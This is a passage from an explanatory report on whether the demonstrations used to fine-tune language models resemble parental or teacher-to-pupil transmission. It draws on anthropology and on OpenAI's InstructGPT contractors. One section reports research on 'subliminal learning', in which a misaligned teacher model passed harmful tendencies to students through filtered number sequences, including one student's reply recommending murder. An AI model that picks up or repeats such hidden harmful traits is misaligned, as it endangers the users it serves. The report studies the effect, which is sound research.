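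Tamariz and colleagues also divided people into "religious" and "non-religious" at the average score and estimated how parents and friends affect a student's chance of being religious. In the Australian data, the chance is 0.10 if neither parents nor friends are religious. Religious parents add 0.42 and religious friends add 0.18, so it is 0.70 for a student with both. By these estimates, 30 percent of students with religious parents and friends are not religious, while only 10 percent of those with neither are religious.

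We can treat these numbers as causes, which the survey doesn't justify, and see what they would imply. Let half of the parents be religious, and let friends be religious as often as students are. If x is the share of religious students, then

x = 0.10 + 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.18x

which gives x ≈ 0.38. Religiosity would fall from 50 percent to 38 percent in one generation, and to about 32 percent in the next, despite having the strongest parental influence of any trait in the survey. This is not a forecast for Australia, but it shows that strong parental influence and rapid change are compatible.

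In the 223 networks that included at least one grandparent, grandparents' religiosity had almost no direct link to the student's (0.06) once the parents' was held fixed, so nearly all of the connection ran through the parents. The link was 0.54 from grandparents to parents and 0.50 from parents to students, which multiply to 0.27 across two generations. If each later generation also lost about half, little of a family's particular level of religiosity would be left after four or five generations. Religion in the wider population could still be stable, because families could drift in opposite directions.

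Students resembled their parents to a similar degree in the United States around 1980 and Australia in the 2020s, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.59 for religion and 0.32 and 0.31 for politics. Tamariz and colleagues take this as a sign that religion and politics are culturally stable, but these correlations don't show how many people held each view in either decade. The correlation with friends for religion rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Tamariz and colleagues suggest that friends now communicate more, or that international students recruited friends of their own nationality. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, and they call for studies that follow people over time.

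### Who teaches hunter-gatherers

Researchers who survey students infer learning from resemblance. Anthropologists have tried to identify the teachers more directly, starting with Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza's 1986 study of the Aka, hunter-gatherers of the Central African Republic. They asked adults, adolescents and children how they had learned 50 skills and pieces of knowledge. Those interviewed attributed 84.5 percent of this learning to parents and grandparents. According to the review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, fathers mainly taught sons and mothers mainly taught daughters.

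McElreath and Strimling object that the only evidence here is what people said about themselves. The anthropologist Robert Aunger argued that such answers often reflect a belief about who ought to teach children. Nobody could check the answers against the Aka's behavior either, because it varied so little. If every man in a camp sets his net the same way, a man's method matches his father's no more closely than anyone else's. Even people who did learn from their parents might eagerly copy a new technique from somebody else.

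Later researchers observed children instead of asking about them, and found that parents accounted for a much smaller share of transmission. In their 2024 reanalysis, Hewlett and colleagues compared several of these observational studies and also included interviews with 421 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia.

| People | Method | Share credited to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Aka of all ages | Interviews about 50 skills | 84.5% (with grandparents) |
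| Tsimane' adults | Interviews about 62 to 81 skills | 45.5% (men), 53.3% (women) |
| Aka infants | Observed teaching | 71.4% |
| Aka in middle childhood | Observed learning of all kinds | 14.1% |
| Aka adolescents | Observed learning of all kinds | 14.4% |
| BaYaka in middle childhood | Observed teaching | 10.7% |
| BaYaka adolescents | Observed teaching | 4.8% |

In middle childhood, other children were the main source, accounting for 56 percent of observed learning among the Aka and 74 percent of observed teaching among the BaYaka. This wasn't because adults were away. *Where innovations flourish* describes a study of Hadza and BaYaka children in which about three quarters of the teaching was from child to child, although adults were within sight or hearing 57 to 69 percent of the time. Among Aka adolescents, 58 percent of observed learning came from adults other than their parents.

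Part of the gap comes from age. Parents do most of the teaching in infancy, so a researcher who observes children only from age five misses the period when parents matter most, while adults recalling their childhood include it. Answers can also depend heavily on the question and the respondent, as they did among the Chabu of Ethiopia. Of 50 adult men asked how they had learned to hunt with spears, 80 percent mentioned their fathers. Of 28 adolescent boys asked with whom they preferred to go spear hunting, 14 percent mentioned theirs.

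Interviewers also record each skill only once, under whoever the person thinks of as its source, while observers record every episode. If a father shows his son how to hold a spear and the boy then practises with friends on fifty afternoons, the friends will dominate the observer's records but be missing from the interviewer's. Observers usually follow a child for only four to eight hours, so they miss some learning too. Hewlett and colleagues point out that children in Aka and similar groups sleep beside their parents until about the age of ten and may learn from them at night.

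The type of trait matters too. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, BaYaka adults and children said they learned the rules of sharing mainly from their parents. Faulty adult memory can't explain the children's answers, but a shared belief about who should teach sharing could. Societies also differ. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* reports two-hour observations of children in two Ethiopian societies. Children of the Nyangatom, who are herders and rank people by age, learned more from parents and other adults than children of the more egalitarian Koygu did.

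Hewlett and colleagues nevertheless think researchers have underestimated the conservative effect of vertical transmission. Siblings, aunts and grandparents probably teach much the same things as parents, so learning from them may preserve traditions in the same way. Counting all close relatives raises the family's share of observed learning to between about a quarter and a half. Hewlett and colleagues hypothesize that innovations are more likely to spread through unrelated people, but none of these observations tracked an innovation. Their hypothesis would usefully refine the prediction by making it depend on whether the teacher knows anything new, rather than on how the teacher is related to the learner.

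### Customs that last across Africa

The third kind of evidence does concern stability. In 1995, Rosalba Guglielmino and colleagues compared customs across African societies and inferred from the stability of some customs that families had passed them on. Hewlett and colleagues explain the reasoning in their 2002 follow-up, which compared 36 ethnic groups on 42 traits, such as the form of marriage. For each of the 630 pairs of groups, they measured how much the two differed in customs, genes and language, and how far apart they lived.

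If two groups live far apart but have similar genes or languages, a custom they share probably came from a common ancestral population and survived their separation. If the groups are neighbours with different genes and languages, one probably borrowed the custom from the other or both took it from a third group. Hewlett and colleagues attribute the first pattern to vertical transmission together with conformity, and the second to horizontal transmission.

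This method can identify long-lasting customs, but it can't test whether parental transmission makes customs last, because it uses a custom's persistence as the sign of parental transmission. It also can't distinguish the influence of parents from that of the rest of the group, since either could have preserved a custom after the migration.

The inference looks stronger than it is because "vertical" has more than one meaning. *Cultural transmission of traditional songs in the Ryukyu Archipelago* explains that researchers who compare whole populations use the word to mean that a daughter population inherits traits from the population it split from. Members of the daughter population could have learned all of those traits from teachers or playmates.

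McElreath and Strimling give language as a counterexample. Children eagerly learn it from people other than their parents, yet it stays similar within groups and different between them for a very long time. The African studies attribute this pattern to transmission from parents.

Migration blends groups whose members copy only their parents. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another hold a custom, everyone copies their parents faithfully, and 2 percent of each group moves to the other every generation. The gap between the groups then shrinks by 4 percent a generation, falling from 80 percentage points to 40 in about 17 generations, or 425 years at 25 years to a generation, and to about 16 points after a thousand years. If neighbouring groups have exchanged members for that long and still differ sharply, something besides parental copying, perhaps conformity, must be preserving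 the difference.

The African comparison and the student surveys both rely on data from a single point in time, so a record of change over time would help. Kandler and colleagues found in simulations that the way a population changes reveals more about how its members learn than a snapshot of its customs does. Even with such a record, they recommend ruling out unlikely paths of transmission instead of trying to identify the one that operated.

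### Whether parents' lessons survive

There is also a little evidence on whether traits learned from parents persist. The most informative study is Aunger's, published in 2000, on food taboos in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. McElreath and Strimling consider it among the best empirical work on the subject. Aunger's analysis suggested that people first acquire their taboos from their parents, but that later learning from other adults has a huge effect on the taboos they end up with. Hewlett and colleagues list the same study among those that found parents to be the main teachers. Both descriptions can be right, because people can later change the taboos their parents taught them.

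*Does Environmental Instability Favor the Production and Horizontal Transmission of Knowledge* examined what people in three Brazilian communities knew about medicinal plants. The researchers expected people in unstable surroundings to learn more from their peers, much as McElreath and Strimling's models would suggest, but parents were the most important source in all three communities. People learned new remedies as adults but typically kept using the ones their parents had taught them, and passed those on. The researchers link this to confidence gained from illness in childhood. Someone who recovered from a fever after drinking a particular tea has a reason to trust that tea, whoever prepared it.

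Parents are almost always a child's first teachers as well as their closest relatives, so a habit picked up from a parent might last because it came from a parent, because it came early, or because the child saw it work. Studies of persistence in people can rarely separate these explanations, but experiments on language models can, because a developer decides what a model learns first and from whom.

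People may also pass on a habit that they no longer follow consistently. *Understanding Cultural Information Flow* (2022) used 14 interviews about housework to study people who had learned two competing ways of doing the same task, one from their parents or grandparents and one from a peer. They taught their own children or grandchildren the family's way, even if they used both. Older siblings who had learned a different way from a peer taught that one to their younger siblings. With so few interviews this is only suggestive, but it would mean that a parent's way of doing a task can survive into the next generation without replacing the alternative in anyone's daily life.

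## The case for parental transmission

Several writers describe AI developers as parents. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, notes "analogies to parents raising a child" but adds that Anthropic has "much greater influence over Claude than a parent" and a commercial motive. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* describes OpenAI as "the parent who sets rules" and teaches manners, and Anthropic as the parent who asks what kind of person the child is becoming. A forum post, *Paternal Narrative Approach to AI Alignment*, lists the labs as the parents and the model as the child.

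All three treat the company as the parent, rather than the people who write its demonstrations, and none uses "parent" as cultural evolution theory does. No author appears to have classed demonstrations as vertical transmission, so the case for doing so is an inference from the theory's criteria.

### What demonstrations share with parents

Demonstrations come early in training, when SFT gives a base model its first habits as an assistant, such as how long its answers are and which requests it refuses. Parental transmission also comes first in the equations for learning from parents and peers.

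A model also can't choose or leave its source, as a teenager can with friends. The developer fixes the set of demonstrations, and SFT penalises the model for giving any of them a low probability. A child learning from two parents has little room to follow the majority or the most successful person, and in theory a model trained with SFT has none.

Later training starts from the habits that the demonstrations set. In preference training, the model usually writes the responses that people judge. Suppose that after SFT it gives a long answer one time in a thousand, and it writes two responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The judges will see about 20 long answers among 20,000, so they will have few chances to reward length even if they prefer long answers. This could be one reason early habits last, if they do.

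But teachers can have these features too. Pupils rarely choose their schoolteachers, and a first piano teacher sets habits that every later teacher has to work with. Descent distinguishes a parent from a teacher, so the case for parental transmission depends on whether the source of the demonstrations is related to the model in any useful sense.

### Who the parent would be

Engineers use the word "parent" in their own sense. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a parent as the model whose weights a developer starts from when fine-tuning, and the child as the resulting model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used much the same convention in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to study family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. A model can have several parents, because some developers merge the weights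 of two or more models.

A parent in this sense passes on weights, which are more like genes than lessons. Human parents usually supply both. The three most plausible candidates for a model's parent differ in how close they come to that:

| Candidate | Descent | Number | Timing | Exclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors who write demonstrations | None | Usually many | After pretraining | Can be the only source of demonstrations |
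| Authors of the pretraining text | No weights of their own, but training on their text produced the base model's | Millions | First | The only source until SFT, but full of disagreement |
| An earlier model of the same family | Yes, if the two share starting weights | One or a few | After pretraining, when it writes demonstrations | Can be the only source of demonstrations |

The contractors have the weakest claim to being the model's parents. They have no weights to pass on, and if a hundred of them contribute equally, each writes 1 percent of the demonstrations.

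The people who wrote the pretraining text fit the role of parents better in timing, because the model learns from them first. Anthropic describes Claude as having emerged "primarily from a vast wealth of human experience". But parents narrow what a child sees, whereas a large part of the internet includes people who use chopsticks, people who use forks and people arguing about both. If these writers are the parents, the demonstrations must be a different kind of transmission, because other people or models wrote them.

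An earlier model is the best candidate for a language model's parent. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019), a review, links vertical (parent-to-child) transmission with simulations in which agents form a chain and each learns a language only from examples produced by the previous agent. A developer who trains each new model on the last one's answers builds much the same chain. Earlier Claude models also drafted some of the text in Anthropic's constitution, and Anthropic trains its models on documents of that kind. Developers tend to choose a model that has performed well to write demonstrations. Children get a loosely similar cue from their parents, who have succeeded in having children.

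A shared brand name doesn't establish descent, though. *Inherited Weights* (2026) defines a family as a set of models with a common pretrained ancestor. If a developer pretrains a new version from scratch, the old version could write all of the new one's demonstrations and still be unrelated to it. Whether the two are related sometimes matters a great deal when a language model learns from demonstrations, although it would hardly matter for people, since a boy can learn to hunt from a neighbour as well as from his father.

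### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences and ask it to name its favourite animal.

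Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when a GPT-4.1 teacher had a favourite animal or tree, students trained on numbers it wrote named that favourite over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

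*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that abilities, which are less simple than animal preferences, can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. One model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent after it was trained on such data from a teacher that was better at the task.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model, and they offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version goes as follows. Let θ be the shared starting weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are θ + d. On any input, this change shifts the model's outputs by about J d, where J is a matrix recording how much each output responds to each weight. If the student starts from θ and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the step is proportional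 to JᵀJ d. Multiplying it by d shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

d · (JᵀJ d) = |J d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the product could be positive or negative.

Even a very weak pull towards the teacher can add up. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested the explanation on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The students learned only from outputs that didn't stand for any digit. The average alignment between their training steps and the direction that would improve digit recognition was just 0.0075, where 1 is perfect alignment. The students still reached an average accuracy of 55 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

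*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause to the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute while processing text. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. This slightly changes the sequences it writes, and training on those sequences shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the trait-related behavior disappeared. Different models represent cats by different directions, so sequences from one model won't necessarily move another towards cats.

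### Relatives, but not only parents

Later experiments tested how much relatedness the effect needs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights, the random numbers a network starts from before pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they need not. They used versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, that differ in their initial weights, in the order of their pretraining text, or in both. They counted the students that ended up giving the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

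| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Text order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Relatedness is therefore a matter of degree, as in a human family. Unrelated models can pass on the trait, but the typical gain is tiny. In a second family of models, OLMo, however, sharing initial weights gave no advantage if the pretraining text differed. Hu, Koyejo and Potts note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that transfer between different models also becomes easier when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

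When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on text the teacher had written, students that were the same model as the teacher no longer had an advantage. Contractors and most models supply demonstrations only as text, so the table is the better guide to ordinary SFT.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with the standard instruction for Qwen models in place. In one set-up, these students mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the instruction was present and 12.9 percent when it was absent, compared with 8.9 percent before training. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get the effect by training all the weights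 in Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't essential. Still, developers can't assume that every hidden trait of a teacher will reach its students.

A trait that does pass from teacher to student can survive many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three teachers to prefer owls and trained a student on numbers generated by each one. They then trained a new student on each student's numbers, and continued to the tenth generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. If every step had lost the same proportion as the first, the tenth students would have mentioned owls in only 0.3 percent. The first step was unusual, however, because only it switched from text about owls to numbers. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three teachers because an unusually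 large share of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain might retain less of the trait.

The word "parent" does not fit these chains well. In the experiments with an instructed teacher, the student starts from the teacher's weights, so one model supplies both the weights and the lessons, as a human parent supplies both genes and teaching. In the owl chains, each student starts as a fresh copy of the original model and learns from the previous student, which makes the two siblings by the engineers' definition. Subliminal learning therefore works better between related models in general, and if siblings count as one generation, some of it is horizontal.

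Even so, this is the closest known case of learning that depends on descent, and human culture has no obvious equivalent. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, compared the effect in Live Science to students who take a class in underwater basket weaving and pick up the professor's addictions to alcohol and gambling. That would be astonishing in a classroom, where teacher and students have separate brains with separate histories, but it is less surprising when the student model is a copy of the teacher.

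A student model can learn most of what demonstrations teach without parental transmission. It can learn to be brief from brief responses, whether its own earlier version, a rival company's model or a contractor wrote them. The student's descent from the writer matters mainly for traits that nobody can see in the text.

### Contractors and the experienced learner

Contractors can't use the hidden channel, because they share no weights with the model. A defender of the parental view could reply that adoptive parents share no genes with their children, yet what they teach is still parental. This reply works better for the developer than for the contractors. Adoptive parents are few, stay for years and decide how to bring up the child. The developer decides what the model should become and tells the contractors what to write, so the contractors seem more like tutors hired by the parents.

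The other main objection is that the model has already learned so much before fine-tuning. According to *Inherited Weights*, a model gets its knowledge, cultural defaults and spread of opinions from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches format. Even the role of assistant isn't new to it. Anthropic's constitution mentions that Claude has encountered ideas about AI, including science-fiction robots, in its training data. A model at the start of SFT is more like a well-read adult who has just moved abroad than an infant. The adult already knows many customs and has to learn which ones people follow there.

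This difference undermines the mathematics of parental transmission as well as the analogy. In the two-parent model, a child whose parents both hold variant B cannot adopt A, but a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability both before and after SFT. If every demonstration showed B, SFT would make A less likely but not impossible, and later training could make it more likely again.

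## The case for teacher-to-pupil transmission

If contractors resemble tutors more than parents, their demonstrations count as oblique transmission. No author appears to have classified the demonstrations this way either, so the case again rests on the theory's criteria.

Contractors are unrelated to the model, as oblique transmission requires. Whether they also belong to the parental generation depends on who the parents are. If the parents are the people who wrote the pretraining text, the contractors are their contemporaries, and some are probably the same people. If the parent is an earlier model, it is harder to say which generation a human contractor belongs to, although a human is not one of the new model's peers.

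Contractors also fit the usual definition of a teacher. Hewlett and colleagues, discussing infants, define teaching as changing one's own behavior to help somebody else learn. A contractor does this by writing a demonstration only so that a model can learn from it, whereas a father who lets his son watch him hunt would be hunting anyway.

The timing of SFT also fits teacher-to-pupil transmission. Among hunter-gatherers, adults other than parents matter more in adolescence, and Hewlett and colleagues suggest this may be because skills such as spear hunting are complex. SFT likewise comes late, when the model already knows a great deal. That earlier learning is a reason to call the contractors teachers rather than parents.

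The content of the demonstrations also supports the teacher-to-pupil model. Garfield and Lew-Levy (2025), in *Teaching is associated with the transmission of opaque culture and leadership*, compared 23 hunter-gatherer societies. They call values and norms "opaque" culture and argue that passing them on often requires teaching. What a particular company wants from its assistant is similarly opaque to a base model. The model's pretraining text includes curt answers, rambling answers and refusals, but little of it shows which of them the company wants.

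### How OpenAI chose and briefed its contractors

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For screening, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model answers and wrote responses to delicate prompts. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written responses from 1 to 7. They therefore selected partly for people who already agreed with them, using soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6.

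Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, and customers of earlier models supplied the other 1,430. Contractors also wrote the responses. There were fewer separate lessons than prompts, because OpenAI built several training examples from a single contractor-written instruction by varying the worked examples that came with it. Many lessons were also short, with half of the responses to contractor-written prompts no longer than 18 tokens.

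Ouyang and colleagues also found that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time when comparing model answers. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening was evidently not needed for agreement. If every comparison were equally contested and nobody declared a tie, 73 percent agreement would mean that about five in six contractors preferred the same answer in each comparison. But these figures only measure agreement in judging answers, and two contractors who prefer the same answer might still write quite different ones.

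More recent pipelines can fill the same roles with models instead of people. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) wanted small models to reflect the values of five countries more closely. They used a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the "expert" demonstrator and had it play both sides of conversations in settings such as a teahouse in Suzhou. Prompts specified the characters, their goals and the cultural background. A GPT-4 model then screened the conversations for quality, and the researchers trained seven smaller models on those that passed.

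The researchers tested the pupils on 44 questions about social values from the World Values Survey. They measured the gap between each model's answers and those of real respondents, where zero is a perfect match. The average gap narrowed for six of the seven models, from 0.60 to 0.51 in the best case, and widened slightly for the seventh.

Liu and colleagues class SFT as imitative learning, a type of human cultural learning in which a learner reproduces what others do. They distinguish it from instructed learning, in which somebody conveys a practice explicitly. To add some instruction, they trained the small models to state the intention behind each turn of a conversation. Their scheme classifies learning by how it happens rather than by its source, so it doesn't settle whether the large model is a teacher or an older peer.

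### Whose lesson it is

A schoolteacher may write the lesson or deliver somebody else's curriculum, and OpenAI's contractors did some of both. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) remarks that OpenAI's description of training its contractors could have been written about the language model. On this view, both the contractors and the model are the researchers' pupils, with the contractors taught first.

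InstructGPT's hedging shows how an instruction can pass through contractors into a model. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model responded that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. That instruction reached the model through the contractors' rankings during preference training, so this isn't direct evidence about demonstrations. But the same researchers also wrote the instructions that guided the demonstrations.

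Another of their experiments suggests that the contractors were largely interchangeable. The researchers split them into five groups and trained a model to predict preferences using four groups at a time. It predicted correctly 72.4 percent of the time for contractors in the groups it had learned from and 69.6 percent for the group left out. If each contractor had been passing on personal tastes, the difference should have been larger. The contractors' judgments could be similar because they shared instructions, or because some answers were so much better than the alternatives that anyone would prefer them.

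However, the guidelines left some choices to the contractors. Contractors wrote 89 percent of the prompts for SFT, so they chose much of the subject matter, though the researchers set the types of prompt and took some ideas from customers' applications. Contractors also chose the wording of their answers, and SFT trains the model on that wording. "About ten minutes" and "Try nine minutes" both satisfy an instruction to write clearly. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that they fitted the model to the contractors' preferences and their own, with some influence from customers. The guideline writers are probably the main source of the model's norms, such as when to hedge, while contractors contribute more of its phrasing and examples.

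The anthropologist William Durham used the term "imposition" for cultural transmission in which a powerful party forces culture on others. Hewlett and colleagues describe it as a type of concerted transmission in which a subgroup or an outside group uses coercion, as when a government makes nomads settle. In SFT, too, a third party decides the content and the learner can't refuse it, a feature that the comparison to a schoolroom leaves out.

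But coercion is a poor description of the rest. The contractors took the work for pay, and 17 of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the pay was fair. SFT does override some of the model's earlier tendencies, but calling this coercion assumes that the model has a will to overcome. Durham's category is therefore more useful for showing who controls the lesson than for describing how it is taught.

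### Forty teachers for one model, one model for millions

Calling the contractors "teachers" doesn't settle whether to apply the prediction for many teachers with one learner or the one for a single teacher with many learners. Training a model on many contractors' demonstrations looks like the first, which is called many-to-one or concerted transmission. Hewlett and colleagues expect this kind of transmission to conserve traditions, make members of a group more alike and keep neighbouring groups different.

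The contractors' influence is concerted only in a loose sense. When a hunter-gatherer camp scolds a child, everyone objects to the same act. OpenAI's contractors mostly answered different SFT prompts, about 320 each if they divided the work equally. Their pressure becomes collective when the model generalises. If one contractor writes briefly about eggs and another about Greek history, the model can learn to write briefly about everything.

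The expected uniformity should carry over to models, because every copy of a trained model has the same weights. Two companies with different guidelines should also produce noticeably different assistants. The expected conservatism carries over less well, because a developer can change what every contractor does by editing a document, while an innovator cannot easily change what a whole village teaches. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while the company was collecting training data, but for the final evaluations the researchers told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Demonstrations from many contractors should therefore be conservative only while the guidelines stay the same.

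Once the model is in use, it answers millions of people, and those who pick up its phrases or opinions are learning by one-to-many transmission. The model is now the teacher, and its pupils are humans, or other models trained on its answers. Aoki and colleagues found that a population with a single teacher carries few distinct traits and is very homogeneous. The effect on users should be weaker, since they also learn from family, colleagues and books.

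Transmission runs from one set of guidelines to about 40 contractors, from the contractors to one model, and from the model to its users. Only the step from contractors to model is many-to-one, and it can still transmit a change quickly because the contractors share the same guidelines.

### When the majority answer takes over

Because there are many contractors, we can also ask whether a model follows the majority of them. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, each a single token, and 70 percent of demonstrators choose A. As with the boiled eggs, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, so in theory the model copies without conformist bias.

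What users see also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before it converts them into probabilities. If p is the model's original probability for A, the new one is

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so

p_T = 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

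This is the same as asking two random demonstrators, and asking another two whenever they disagree. As the temperature approaches zero, the model comes to give its most likely token, A, every time.

A person who observes three others and always follows the majority would adopt A about 78 percent of the time, so a temperature of 0.5 favors the majority more strongly than the most conformist learner in that model does. Only the results are similar, because conformist bias affects what a person learns, whereas temperature leaves the model's weights unchanged. Setting the temperature back to 1 recovers the 30 percent who said B. The minority answer is harder to recover if a developer trains a second model on answers the first gave at a temperature of 0.5, then runs the second at the same setting. A's share would rise from 84 percent of the first model's answers to 97 percent of the second's.

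The example ignores, among other things, that demonstrators who agree may word their answers differently. This can reverse the result, because a low temperature favors the most common token, which may not belong to the most common opinion. Suppose the 70 percent who favor A use seven equally common wordings, each with a different first token, while everyone who favors B writes the same word. B is then the most likely first token, at 30 percent against 10 percent for each version of A. At a temperature near zero the model would always answer B, and at 0.5 it would give some version of A only 44 percent of the time.

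The example also assumes that the model sees many answers to one prompt and reaches the lowest possible loss. In practice it usually sees one answer per prompt and has to generalise from similar prompts, while its habits from pretraining still partly shape what it writes. It may also see that one answer many times. OpenAI's SFT models went through the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass they began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of predicting new ones, although human ratings continued to improve. If only one contractor has answered a prompt, repeated passes push the probability of that answer towards 1, whatever the other 39 would have written.

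Preference training can favor the majority far more strongly than SFT does. If 70 percent of the contractors' comparisons favor A, the scoring model that OpenAI trained on them should rate A above B by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. OpenAI then trained the language model to score well, with a penalty of weight 0.02 for moving away from the SFT model. With no other term in the objective, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's odds of A by e^(0.85/0.02), or about e^42, so the model would practically never answer B. Real training may stop well short of that point, and OpenAI sometimes added a pretraining term that also limited the shift. Even so, a released model that always gives the majority's answer may not have learned to do so from its demonstrations.

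### Teachers who don't practise what they teach

Demonstrators may not hold the variants they demonstrate, whereas in the usual equations learners copy variants that other people hold. A contractor who prefers long explanations may write short ones because the instructions ask for them, and Llama 3.1 70B was playing characters. A survey of the contractors' own habits could therefore be a poor guide to what the model learns.

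The oblique classification still holds despite this objection, since a teacher who has lost their faith can still teach the catechism, and the pupils learn what they hear. But the objection does mean that p has to be the share of demonstrations that contain a variant, not the share of contractors who hold it. It also means that a habit could survive in guidelines and in successive models even when no contractor would choose it, whereas a human custom rarely lasts long if nobody believes in it or practises it.

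Unlike most teachers, contractors also don't see their pupil's mistakes while they write. A piano teacher who hears a wrong note can return to that bar. In SFT, contractors finish the demonstrations before training starts, so they are more like textbook writers. They do respond to the model's own answers during preference training, but they rank those answers rather than correct them.

A more basic objection is that a contractor has little stake in how well the model learns. Evolutionary theorists have struggled to explain why anyone teaches unrelated children, because teaching them burdens the teacher and benefits other people's descendants. *When to retire* (Goto and Plotkin, 2026) cites Shimodaira and Ohtsuki (2026), who found that selection increasingly disfavors teaching as oblique transmission becomes more likely. Goto and Plotkin then offer an explanation that doesn't depend on kinship.

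In their model, everyone begins as a hunter, and some people later retire to teach. Teachers neither hunt nor have children, but they help novices become experts. Hunters share their food with the whole group. Two groups with different retirement customs compete for the same territory, and the one whose members have the larger expected lifetime return from hunting displaces the other.

The table compares three groups, using figures calculated for this report from their formulas and the values in one of their examples. A novice's return is set at 1 and an expert's at 3, and the model's unit of time is treated as a year.

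| Group | Return per person per year | Average years as a hunter | Lifetime return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teachers, any size | 1.04 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| 100 people, one of them a teacher | 1.35 | 33.3 | 44.8 |
| 25 people, one of them a teacher | 1.31 | 21.8 | 28.5 |

One teacher is worth having in the group of 100 but not in the group of 25. In this example teachers live for only two years on average, so the small group has to retire its hunters often to keep even one teacher, and each person spends far fewer years hunting. The threshold is

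n_crit = (1 + d_T/d_H) × (h₀ + h₁η)(1 + η) / ((h₁ − h₀)ν)

where d_T and d_H are the death rates of teachers and hunters, h₀ and h₁ are the returns of novices and experts, η measures how easily hunters learn alone, and ν measures how much each teacher helps. With the values in the table, the threshold is about 57 people. The custom also has to begin in a group at least that large. Somebody who retired alone would have no pupils with the same custom, and so no share in the benefit.

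Demonstrations easily meet the condition about size. A developer has to teach a lesson only once, and everyone who uses the model can benefit from it. The training also takes little computing power. For OpenAI's largest model, SFT took about 0.13 percent of the computing power used for pretraining.

Contractors fail only the condition about sharing. In Goto and Plotkin's model, teachers eat better when their pupils hunt better, whereas a contractor on a fixed fee earns the same however well the model performs. The developer does profit from a better model, so in this respect the developer is the teacher and the contractors are its hired staff. Screening tests and the prospect of further work can encourage contractors to be careful, but these incentives depend on whether the demonstrations pass the developer's checks, not on how well the model learns from them.

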